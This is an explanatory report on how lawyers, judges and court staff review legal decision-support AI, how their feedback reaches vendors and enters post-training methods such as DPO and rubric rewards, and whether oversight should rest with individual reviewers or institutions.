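# Human review and feedback in deployed legal AI

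## Legal decision-support AI and the people who check it

A legal decision-support tool is software that informs a legal decision but leaves it to a person. Lawyers use such tools to research and draft, judges consult them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and court staff use them to sort, transcribe and translate. The tool's reviewer is the lawyer, judge or official who checks its output in live use. Adoption has been quick. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites two surveys. In one, the share of legal professionals using generative AI (software that produces text on request) rose from 14% to 26% within a year. In the other, more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool.

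Lawyers' duty to check their work predates generative AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a federal court in New York applied ordinary rules on verifying a filing to sanction lawyers who had submitted chatbot-generated citations to cases that did not exist. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, likewise applied existing duties of competence and candour to generative tools. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less where earlier testing gives reasonable grounds to rely on the results.

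The checking a legal AI tool needs depends on what the tool produces and who will act on it. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) sort the uses of legal AI by user (judge, lawyer or member of the public) and by purpose, separating tasks such as summarising case law from judgments such as deciding liability. A partner in a law firm can still correct a junior's summary before it does harm, whereas a ruling can deprive a defendant of money or liberty.

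### Four kinds of tool

Research and drafting assistants take an instruction and return text, such as a memo with citations, a summary of a case, or a first draft of a contract or brief. Thomson Reuters (2026), which publishes the Westlaw legal database, describes a typical assignment from its own test set. The assistant receives an antitrust complaint and no other document, and must write a client memo covering the facts, the law on each claim and any defences that may be viable. The reviewer is the lawyer who will send or sign the work. They can accept the draft, edit it, discard it and do the work by hand, or escalate, which in a law firm usually means asking a more senior colleague about a doubtful point.

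Vendors build tools to help with this check. *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) describes those in CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters assistant: warnings about overruled cases, a ledger of the sources used, and a function that shows every assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages. Colbert heads the product's litigation arm, so the account comes from the seller. Such tools help with what Williams calls errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misstated holding, because the error appears on the page. Errors of omission are harder to catch. If a memo leaves out the controlling case, nothing in the memo shows that the case is missing, and a lawyer finds it only by redoing the research.

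Document-review classifiers are used in litigation, where a party may have to search a very large collection for documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or not, and the classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) learns from those labels and scores the remaining documents. The profession calls this technology-assisted review. The reviewers are the lawyers on the case, who can confirm or change a label, or refer a document to a supervising lawyer if, for example, it may be privileged. Williams points out that two standard measures apply because the collection is fixed. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the process found, and precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. If a collection holds 1,000 relevant documents and the classifier selects 1,200, of which 900 are relevant, recall is 90% and precision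 is 75%. These measures can't be calculated for a drafted brief, because there is no fixed set of possible briefs.

Criminal courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest. Most current instruments use older statistical formulas rather than machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American example, combines nine facts, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest. Staff look up the first two in a Release Conditions Matrix, a locally made grid that matches scores to levels of supervision. The matrix is a guideline, and a judicial officer always makes the final decision, according to APPR's *Promoting Success*, a page from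 the project that supports the PSA. The judge can adopt the suggested level or choose a stricter or milder one, and can consider information the scores omit, such as the defendant's job or what the prosecutor reports.

An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from a recommendation, whether the result is stricter or milder. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) uses "override" only for stricter decisions and calls milder ones "underrides". In its data from one large county in the southeastern United States, judges departed from the recommendation in 47% of 8,486 cases. Pretrial officers had recommended detention for 78% of defendants and judges detained 39%, and 3,635 of the 3,987 departures were releases against advice to detain. The matrix contains no option to detain, so the officers added that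 advice themselves. The 47% therefore measures how often judges disagreed with officers who had seen the score, and is a poor guide to how often judges reject the score itself.

Courts and agencies also use tools to sort incoming cases by type or urgency, transcribe hearings, translate documents and summarise files. A clerk, caseworker or judge reviews the output, and can correct the text, move the case, or hand the matter to a human translator or a more senior official. India's Supreme Court has a translation tool, SUVAS, and a research aid for judges, SUPACE. Rules in this area tend to depend on how a tool is used. The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 bars the district judiciary from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning, but permits translation and administrative work if someone verifies it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies the policy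 as the first from an Indian court. The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law. In New York, the court system's approval of a product means only that it is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task.

### Every output, a sample, or the whole system

*Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, 2025) recommends closer human review for riskier uses. For minimal-risk uses, such as summarising a meeting, the consortium asks for a "human-on-the-loop", a person who generally supervises the output. For legal research and drafting briefs, it asks for a "human-in-the-loop", who checks facts, revises the text and makes the final decision. The consortium uses "decision-support" more narrowly than this section does, to mean tools that help judges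 decide, and rates these tools high-risk. It rejects some uses regardless of review, including automated decisions on incarceration and assessments of a witness's credibility.

Those two phrases describe how closely a person is involved. How much of the output anybody examines is a separate choice.

Courts usually require people who file documents to review every AI output. New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, contains a model rule that judges may adopt. The rule requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material, and the signature certifies that the review took place. This review can protect the particular client or defendant, but it takes time on every document.

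In sampling, a reviewer thoroughly checks a random selection of outputs and infers an error rate for the rest. Six faulty summaries in a random sample of 200 would suggest an error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. Nobody reads the other summaries before they go out, so sampling suits work where a single mistake does limited damage or where someone will catch it later. Williams argues that statistical methods do not carry over from document review to generated documents, because a judgment about one output does not generalise. That is right about any particular brief, but it does not rule out estimating an error rate for a narrow task that a tool performs thousands of times. Williams's list of what the courts need includes failure rates for each task.

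Monitoring the whole system means tracking results over time. Under APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local policy team should meet regularly, review how many released people returned to court and stayed arrest-free, and change the matrix if the figures warrant it. A judge handling one case at a time cannot see these patterns. It is less settled what to track for generative tools. The share of drafts that reviewers accept unaltered is easy to record, but as Williams notes, a high share may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology surveyed the field through three workshops and a literature review. NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for guidance on methods and lists open questions, including how often to monitor, how monitoring relates to auditing, and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

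### How feedback changes a model

A deployed model does not normally learn while people use it. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, stay the same until the developer trains it further and releases a new version. A correction may hold for the rest of a conversation, because the earlier exchange remains part of the input, but a colleague who opens a new conversation can meet the same mistake. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that collect feedback from ordinary users and periodically retrain on new batches of it. When a judge overrides a risk score, the formula stays the same. Document-review classifiers, however, can update during a case as lawyers code more documents.

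Post-training is further training of an already trained model, and reviewers' work can enter it in several ways. The most direct is supervised fine-tuning on corrected text. The developer pairs the original request with the corrected version and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each successive word of that version. If an assistant's memo gives the deadline for bringing a claim as six years and the lawyer changes it to three, the training example contains the request and the corrected memo, but no record that "six" was the error.

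Preference training does use that contrast. It makes responses that people rated higher more likely and those they rated lower less likely. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it without straying too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function (a number that training tries to make small) can replace both steps. The method, DPO, minimises

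$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where

- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one;
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it;
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before this training;
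- $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ above the reference (negative if it has fallen), and $m$, the log-ratio margin, is that amount for the preferred answer minus the same amount for the rejected one;
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference (the default in the paper is 0.1);
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

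In the memo example, the reviewer prefers the correct version, "three years", to the wrong one, "six years". If the model in training has raised the log-probability of the correct version by 6 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the wrong version by 4, the log-ratio margin is 10. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the scaled margin is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the reviewer had clicked on the wrong version by mistake, the margin would be −10, $\sigma(-1)$ would be about 0.27, and the loss would be about 1.31. Because training lowers the loss, it would then push the model towards "six years".

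The reversed label also has a larger effect on the model. Each pair's gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment to the model's weights) is multiplied by a factor that grows with how badly the model currently orders the two answers, according to the label. The formula has no term for whether the label is legally correct. Here the factor is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the reversed one. At the very start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, the margin is zero and a right and a wrong label have equally large effects in opposite directions.

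A lawyer's edit can be treated as a preference pair, with the corrected draft preferred to the original, but it doesn't fit the standard DPO recipe exactly. That recipe assumes both answers come from the reference model, whereas the lawyer wrote part of the corrected draft. When the data come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch. Single ratings, such as a thumbs-up on one answer with no alternative to compare, need a different loss function.

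Reinforcement learning against a rubric moves the expert's judgment to an earlier point. A rubric is a list of criteria, written by experts or derived from their answers, against which a grader marks each output. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward for a response $\hat{y}$ to a request $x$:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

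Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. A memo that gives the right deadline (weight 1.0) and is concise (0.3) but misses the controlling case (1.0) scores 1.3 out of 2.3, or 0.57. In training, the model produced 16 responses to each request, a second model graded them, and the update made the higher-scoring ones more likely. On HealthBench, a medical test, the model scored 34.8% after training on human-written rubrics and 20.4% after fine-tuning on expert answers. HealthBench grades by rubric, which probably favours the first method. The experiment also used only one small model.

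The same approach is now used in law. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, trained an openly available model on about 1,750 simulated client matters. Each matter had an expert rubric averaging about 50 pass-or-fail criteria, and another model did the grading. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, published in August 2026, reports that the trained model met every criterion on almost twice as many unseen tasks as before, a gain of 9 percentage points. Harvey used no customer data, so the improvement did not come from lawyers correcting the product at work. Rubrics can also be combined with preference pairs, and *LexReward* (2026) derives both from a taxonomy of legal quality.

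A rubric lets a small amount of expert time shape many training steps, so a badly chosen criterion also affects many steps. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes one safeguard. Experts grade a fixed set of outputs once, the developers turn those grades into weighted criteria, and training begins only after the rubric reproduces the experts' ranking. The experts then grade new outputs from time to time to check whether the rubric also fits work beyond the first set.

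## How a reviewer's correction reaches the developer

A lawyer who finds a mistake in a draft can often fix it within minutes, but fixing the tool takes longer and depends on people the lawyer may never meet. Someone has to record the correction, send it on with enough context, sort it, reproduce the fault, choose and release a fix, and then tell the lawyer what happened.

### Recording, sorting and reproducing a fault

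Explicit feedback usually starts when a user clicks a button. Relativity's *Feedback options*, a help page from May 2026, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons and an optional comment box in aiR Assist, an assistant within the company's software for litigation documents. Users also occasionally receive a survey in which they rate the assistant's responses on a five-point scale from "Not helpful" to "Very helpful". Ironclad, whose assistant Jurist drafts and summarises contracts, and Blue J, which sells a tax research tool, use the same icons with optional comments.

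Vendors can collect implicit feedback without asking users to click anything, but it may contain little about legal quality. Harvey counts log-ins and prompts, and records which features people use and how they move around the platform. Its published list of usage data, last updated in July 2025, includes neither ratings nor the edits lawyers make to a draft. Such data can show that a firm has stopped using a feature, but not that a memo misstated the law. If a lawyer fixes the memo in a word processor, the vendor may never learn of the error.

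To investigate a complaint, staff need the request, the answer, any source passages the tool retrieved, the date and the model version. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, recommend that courts record the model and version because a result may disappear after an update. Vendors often don't receive all of this information. Ironclad treats feedback as anonymous, which makes it hard to ask the analyst a follow-up question. Blue J does not review users' content unless they opt in, and does not specify whether sending a comment counts as opting in. One of the comments it offers as a good example is "The cited case doesn't seem relevant to this scenario". Staff would need the question and the answer to know which case and scenario the user meant.

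Staff then sort the feedback. *Usage of feedback for training the AI*, from the contract-review software company Legartis, describes how the company separates comments about a playbook from comments about the AI's performance. A playbook is a set of positions that a customer wants its contracts to follow, such as the longest payment period it will accept. If the playbook allows 60 days and the reviewing lawyer objects when the tool passes a 60-day clause, the tool has applied the rule correctly and the customer needs to change the rule. Sorting is also the natural point for a feedback audit, in which someone other than the contributor checks whether a comment is accurate and honest enough to use.

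To reproduce the fault, an engineer sends the same request to the same version and examines each step. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a fault may appear in some runs and not in others, and one or two good answers are weak evidence that it is absent. If an error occurs in 15% of runs, five runs in a row will show no error about 44% of the time ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$), and twenty in a row only about 4% of the time.

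A reviewer may also be unable to tell from the finished text what caused an error. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to examine how a federal agency had answered public comments when it withdrew a set of environmental regulations. The model searched a docket of 88,800 comments and wrote a memo with citations in 18 minutes. Its search log showed that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A reviewer might report that the memo left out an important objection, but only someone with the log could trace the omission to the ten-result limit.

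### What staff can change

Legal research tools commonly search a store of legal materials and pass the passages they find to a language model, which writes the answer. If a record in the store is missing or out of date, staff can correct it for every user. If the records are sound but the search is at fault, engineers have to change the index the tool uses to find passages. Ho and Martin asked a Westlaw tool to compare several states' laws on open meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on funding municipal pensions, for Texas it substituted parts of the Election Code, and for Tennessee it gave no answer, although Tennessee has an Open Meetings Act. These errors suggest that the search returned the wrong statute, but engineers would have to check the log to confirm it.

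Staff can also change the standing instructions that the tool adds to each request. This is quick, but it covers only problems that someone has already identified. In *The tool followed my instructions*, Schlegel, a judge, describes an AI tool that analysed a matter as he had instructed. His law clerk then noticed that the case might be moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. Schlegel could instruct the tool to check for mootness before it reaches the merits, and he expects this might help the next time mootness is the issue, but his clerk had noticed the problem without being told to look for it. Because Schlegel controls the instructions, he can make some corrections without involving a developer.

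Adding the failed request to the evaluation set, the fixed questions that developers use to compare versions, shows whether a repair has worked and whether a later version brings the fault back. It doesn't repair the fault itself, so it belongs alongside most other remedies.

A correction can become a training example too. This suits a fault that recurs across many different requests and persists after staff change the instructions, such as overstating how strongly a case supports a point. The same example should not be used for both training and evaluation, because a model that has trained on the answer may pass the test without improving on anything else. Staff with one good correction therefore have to choose between the two uses or write new variants.

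Staff may also decide to change nothing. The reviewer may have been wrong or may just prefer a different style, or the fix might harm more answers than it improves. A record of the complaint is still useful, since several similar complaints may reveal a fault that first looked like an isolated error.

### An overruled case cited as good law

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI research assistant whether a tenant can end a lease early. The assistant's memo relies on a 1998 case that a higher court overruled in 2023. The lawyer discovers this while checking citations, removes the case, clicks the thumbs-down icon and writes, "The 2023 decision overruled this case on early termination." A legally trained member of staff who has the name of the later decision can confirm the correction by reading that decision.

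Staff repeat the request and look at what the search passed to the model. The remedy depends on what they find:

- **The database does not link the two decisions.** Staff add the link, and later searches can then show the 1998 case as overruled.
- **The database marks the case as overruled, but the model receives only the text of the opinion.** Engineers change the index so that the warning accompanies the text.
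- **The model receives the warning and still presents the case as good law.** Staff tighten the instructions, or add an automatic check that compares every citation in the finished memo with the database.
- **The search finds nothing useful, and the model supplies the case from its training.** Engineers restrict the tool to citing cases it has retrieved.
- **The 2023 decision overruled the case on a different point.** The case is still good law on early termination, so staff leave the tool alone and explain why to the lawyer.

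Whenever the lawyer is right, the tenant's question also goes into the evaluation set. Alongside it, the set needs questions whose best answer is a case that courts have criticised but never overruled. Without them, a crude fix that removed every case a later court has criticised would pass the test while making the tool worse.

Retraining is usually the wrong remedy here because the legal status of a case can change on any day a court sits, and a deployed model's weights cannot be updated that quickly. Staff can look up a database entry, correct it and confirm the correction, but the weights contain no such entry. Training on one corrected memo shifts the probabilities of many answers. It may have no effect on a differently worded question, or it may steer the model away from the 1998 case on points where the case is still sound. If the search still passes the old opinion to the model without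 a warning, the retrained model will be working from the same misleading material. A thumbs-down applies to the whole memo, so preference training on that rating would make the accurate passages less likely along with the bad citation.

Retraining becomes reasonable if tests show that the model often ignores warnings it has received. The training examples should then cover many overruled cases, so that the model learns to act on the warning no matter which case it is attached to.

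The choice of remedy also affects how soon users benefit. A corrected database entry can go live the same day. New instructions affect every request, so developers should run the evaluation set before releasing them. New weights need the most testing because they can alter any answer. The lawyer fixed the memo long before any of these changes, but would still benefit from a reply. A lawyer who learns that the vendor repaired a single database entry without looking for similar gaps has good reason to keep checking every citation.

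### What four vendors disclose

The four vendors' help pages give only part of this sequence:

| Channel | Who handles feedback | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity (aiR Assist) | Not stated | Monitoring quality, finding recurring issues, and "future model behavior and tuning" |
| Ironclad (Jurist) | Not stated | To "tailor and refine the AI model" for all users |
| Blue J | "Our team" | Improving the quality and relevance of answers |
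| Legartis | The product team, by hand, at regular intervals | Improving "the quality of our AI" |

None of the four explains whether feedback changes a model's weights. Relativity comes closest with "tuning", which often means further training but can also mean adjusting instructions or search settings. Ironclad's wording suggests a change to the model itself, but a company could use the same words after rewriting a product's instructions. Legartis uses "training" in its title but describes people working through comments and doesn't mention a training run.

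Each page has gaps. Relativity doesn't specify whether a rating is sent with the prompt, the answer or the documents behind it. aiR Assist was still in a programme for early users in May 2026, so its feedback channel may change before general release. Ironclad calls feedback anonymous but doesn't explain what happens if a comment names a client or counterparty. Blue J gives the fullest advice on writing a useful comment, asking users to state what was wrong or missing and what they had expected, but it doesn't say whether the team that reads the comments includes tax lawyers. Legartis describes how comments are sorted, but it explains what happens next only for those about AI performance and doesn't say who deals with those about the playbook.

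None of these help pages includes a promise to reply to the reviewer. Ironclad states that a rating doesn't affect the current session, so an analyst who reports a missing point still has to add it to the memo. A customer's contract may answer some of the questions these pages leave open, but a lawyer deciding whether to write a comment is more likely to see the help page than the contract.

### Judges' reports and the Los Angeles pilot

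The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, according to David Slayton, the court's chief executive, in *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters investigation republished by LAist. The contract is worth about $314,000. The pilot should run into early 2027, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

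Learned Hand's joint announcement with the court explains that judicial officers upload case materials and receive research, analysis and drafts linked to the case file. KFI AM 640 reports that the software can also use samples of a judge's own writing. Judges must review and edit any draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Those edits would be detailed feedback, but neither the announcement nor the two news reports indicate whether Learned Hand sees them, who collects judges' reports of errors, or what feedback, if any, the company receives.

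The court evaluates the tool every quarter, so someone there presumably collects the judges' experiences with it. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the court holds the tool to the standards it expects of law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and sound analysis. Officials would not detail the criteria for extending the tool to criminal and family cases.

Accounts of how judges use the tool also conflict. The spokesperson said the tool is tested on motions the court has already decided, although the contract allows live cases. In June, Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) reported that Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil judges, denied that they were using generative AI to draft orders. That is hard to reconcile with Slayton's description unless the drafts are only test exercises. The difference affects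 feedback because, on a decided motion, the court can compare the tool's draft with the judge's actual ruling. In a live case, a judge who reads the draft before ruling is no longer an independent check on it.

A correction in Los Angeles might also have to pass through two companies. Learned Hand builds on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It can presumably change its own instructions, search and tests, but the company that trained an underlying model may have to fix any fault in that model.

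Riverside County's superior court has a $10,000 agreement to test the same tool, and emails obtained by CalMatters give a rare view of how feedback reaches the developer. Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, asked a court executive to list the motions and workflows "that generate the most pain". About two weeks later, she named disputes over the exchange of evidence and over attorney fees, among others. This exchange was directly between the court's management and the head of the company, and it concerned what to build next. Seven civil and probate attorneys use the tool, and LAist's report does not describe how they report a bad memo.

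Michigan's Supreme Court tested the tool before signing a contract. According to Learned Hand (2025), pilot users compared its output with the court's own work in past cases. That past work resembles an evaluation set, and a court could repeat the comparison after each update. By May 2026, the company had published no results from its tests of accuracy and bias.

Confidentiality rules limit how much a court can attach to an error report. California's rule 10.430, in *Part 2 · Administration of the Judicial Branch*, counts a generative AI system as "public" if anyone other than court staff or judicial officers can access the data a court enters or use it for training. Read literally, the definition would cover a product whose engineers open a judge's prompt to reproduce a fault. Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) tells staff who use public systems to opt out of data collection if possible.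 The court also makes users responsible for correcting errors in any AI material they use, which they can do without reporting the errors to the vendor.

Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run its own test environment, under contracts that bar vendors from keeping prompts or training on them and limit which vendor staff can see them. Court staff would then have to reproduce most faults themselves and send the vendor a version without the case details. Ho and Martin also suggest regular sessions in which judges and clerks describe unexpected failures, so that they learn about errors found in other chambers even if the vendor never fixes them.

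## Who should supervise: the individual reviewer or the institution

Responsibility for a legal AI tool can rest mainly with the person who uses it or mainly with the organisation that deploys it. If it rests with the user, the lawyer or judge on the case reads each output, corrects it and answers for the result. If it rests with the organisation, a court, law firm or specialist body tests the tool, tracks its results across many cases, and changes or withdraws it if the results are poor. Most people want both, but they disagree about which to rely on when a tool goes wrong, and therefore about where the time, training and money should go.

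### The case for the lawyer or judge on the case

The person handling a case knows things about it that no committee does. Suppose an AI assistant's memo advises that a client's claim for an old debt is out of time. The memo may state the limitation period correctly, and a tester checking it against the statute would pass it. But the lawyer has read the file and remembers a letter in which the debtor admitted owing the money, which in English law can restart that period. Only someone who knows the file can tell that the memo is wrong for this client.

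An individual reviewer can also act on a case immediately, which a committee that meets quarterly cannot do. A lawyer can discard a draft, and a judge can release a defendant whom officials wanted to detain, as judges often did in the county that Bechtel and colleagues studied.

Professional rules place the consequences on the same person. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts lists several rules as relevant to AI, including the American Bar Association's Model Rules on competence, confidentiality and supervision, and the parts of the Model Code of Judicial Conduct on impartiality, competence and the supervision of staff. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority issued a warning notice on AI in August 2026. According to Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), the regulator expects every authority put before a court to be genuine, relevant and verifiable, and does not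 regard reliance on an AI output as a suitable defence.

R Street, a US think tank that favours light regulation, considers these duties sufficient. Lawyers overstated arguments and cited irrelevant precedents long before they had computers, so in its view a special rule requiring them to review AI-assisted work repeats an existing obligation. Bar associations or court systems in 38 states have issued policies, rules or guidance on AI, and R Street warns that complying with them could cancel out the benefits of the tools.

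Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several of the 13 judges interviewed by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports state courts across the US, already treat generative AI like a judicial intern. They set the task, check the work and take responsibility for it. The analogy is limited because a deployed model does not retain corrections as an intern usually would. The supervisor's experience also matters. Schlegel, in *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, objects to the idea that review by any human is enough, especially for draft judicial opinions.

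*Better together*, an article on fairness and the EU's AI Act, identifies three reasons in the literature for human oversight. A person may catch bias and error, can be held accountable where a machine has no legal liability, and can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The second and third reasons favour the individual reviewer over the institution. When many people share responsibility, it may be hard to hold any of them to account, and a committee that never meets the defendant cannot weigh the defendant's circumstances.

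Judicial independence is another reason to leave supervision with judges. The state appoints a judge to decide the case, and the parties can address that judge. If a supervisory body tracked how often each judge departed from a tool's output, judges might feel pressure to follow the tool, and the body would then be influencing rulings without hearing the parties.

The argument from consequences is weaker for judges than for lawyers. R Street notes that judges face few formal consequences for AI-generated errors. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, misstated outcomes and allegations that nobody had made. In January 2026 the California Senate passed SB 574, which would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI but wouldn't help them find errors.

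### How law firms divide up the checking

The Legal Futures article, by Rafael Patron of an Italian association of AI professionals, gives an example of everyday supervision. A trainee gives a partner a research note on limitation, drafted with an AI tool and citing six authorities, all of them real. The partner checks the citations, finds the conclusion convincing and signs the note off. Nobody has checked whether the note applies the right legal test or omits a point that would change the advice. A junior's own draft often shows doubt through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, but an AI-assisted draft tends to read as finished.

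Patron cites two databases of court cases with confirmed or suspected AI fabrications, one with 81 UK entries and the other with 2,149 worldwide. Both count mistakes that somebody caught. An analysis that is plausible and properly cited but wrong would not appear in either.

A partner who re-examined everything would lose the time the tool had saved, so Patron recommends sorting tasks by the consequences of an error. For a covering letter or a chronology, where an error matters least, the supervisor reads the draft as they would a junior's and checks it against the file. An error matters most in a note that a client will use to decide whether to sue, a skeleton argument (an advocate's written outline of a case) or advice on a major decision. Research summaries and document reviews fall in between, because the tool narrows down the material and a person decides what matters.

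This scheme leaves supervision with the partner, but it works only if someone at the firm defines the categories, gives partners enough time to test high-stakes work, and notices when a research summary has become the basis for advice. A sole practitioner has to do all of this alone.

### The US court risk tiers

US court guidance sorts tasks in a similar way. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, a joint body of the NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute, set out four tiers in *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* in February 2025 and revised them that August.

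| Tier | Examples, February 2025 | Changes, August 2025 | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Meeting summaries, first drafts of emails | Adds routine dashboards and courthouse wayfinding kiosks | General supervision |
| Moderate | Research on a reliable platform, drafting an opinion | Removes opinions; adds transcription and routine procedural filings | Verify citations and accuracy |
| High | Predicting risk for pretrial release or sentencing | Adds substantive briefs and opinions | Review, revise and make the final decision |
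| Unacceptable | Automated decisions on incarceration, housing or family relations | Adds judging a witness's credibility | None: AI should not make the decision |

The main change concerns draft opinions. In February, a judge who used AI to draft an opinion had to verify the citations and the quality of the text. By August, the consortium had moved opinion drafting to the high-risk tier because opinions directly affect precedent and individual rights. The NCSC web page on the tiers and R Street's summary both list it as moderate risk, so the advice a judge gets depends on which source the judge reads.

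The tiers mostly concern individual review, but the August version also covers cases where that review is not enough. It rejects some uses regardless of review, including those where an AI's first draft might improperly influence the final decision without the judge knowing.

Both versions also give the institution a role. The February guide recommends diverse oversight committees and regular reviews of how tools perform. The August guide recommends boards of judges, legal scholars, technologists and ethics experts, and suggests that tools could include a way for users to flag problems. Neither guide explains who should receive users' reports or how a committee would use them.

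### The case for the institution

A reviewer sees only the outputs in their own cases. Suppose a transcription tool makes more errors with one regional accent than with others. Each judge corrects a few garbled transcripts and attributes the errors to poor courtroom audio. The pattern appears only when someone compares error rates by accent across many hearings, and no single judge has those records.

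A reviewer who spots a pattern of errors usually cannot fix its cause, and may correct a hundred memos only to find the same error in the next one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly argues for supervising the system: if a court orders an agency to improve an algorithm, the improvement reaches every case the algorithm handles, whereas correcting one human official does not correct the official's colleagues. A bad change to the algorithm also reaches every case.

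The institution also controls the conditions in which individuals review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes oversight as a problem of organisational design before it is one of interface design. Its remedies for over-reliance include:

- having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation;
- showing a range instead of a single figure;
- asking for written reasons when a reviewer agrees with the tool, as well as when they disagree;
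- keeping workloads low enough for people to think;
- auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

A judge acting alone could adopt the first of these, but a court has to set workloads, and someone other than the reviewer has to audit agreements.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) traces the call for institutional oversight to evidence that people may supervise AI systems poorly. One proposal would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. Usually, an institution instead buys a tool and assumes that its staff will catch the mistakes.

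*Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) applies the debate to courts. Under the AI Act, a court that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to competent people, and the obvious candidates are the judges who use it. Banks calls them judges "in the loop" because they review each output and decide whether to follow, disregard or override it. After considering judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that overseeing such a system is too big a task for them alone and proposes a different way of involving them. The article's keywords include selective adherence, the tendency to follow a tool's advice when it matches what one already believes. A judge with that tendency may override the tool often and still be a poor check on it, because the overrides reflect the judge's expectations rather than the tool's errors.

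*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), from Tilburg University, goes further and asks whether judges have the capacities that the AI Act expects of overseers. It argues that responsibility should not rest on judges alone, because they may lack full control over the systems. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that combine "human design", a say in how the system is built and configured, with human review of its results. It also discusses the criticism that a nominal human check can make careless deployment look legitimate. For example, a court might defend a tool whose test results don't justify its use by pointing out that a judge signs each order.

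Supervision by individual judges also raises a concern about equal treatment. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, a doctoral project at the universities of Amsterdam and Tilburg, warns that judges may use their discretion over a tool in very different ways. Similar litigants could then be treated differently because one judge follows the tool and another distrusts it. Judges already differ, so this matters most where a court bought the tool to make decisions more consistent.

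Institutional oversight has its own weaknesses. An institution may not want to find fault with a tool it chose and paid for. In Los Angeles, for example, the court that bought the tool also evaluates it. An oversight body may also approve a tool that performs well on average but fails in unusual cases, where a lawyer with the file is best placed to catch the errors. It also depends on reviewers for much of its information, and confidentiality may limit what they can send.

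### Correctness and legal procedure

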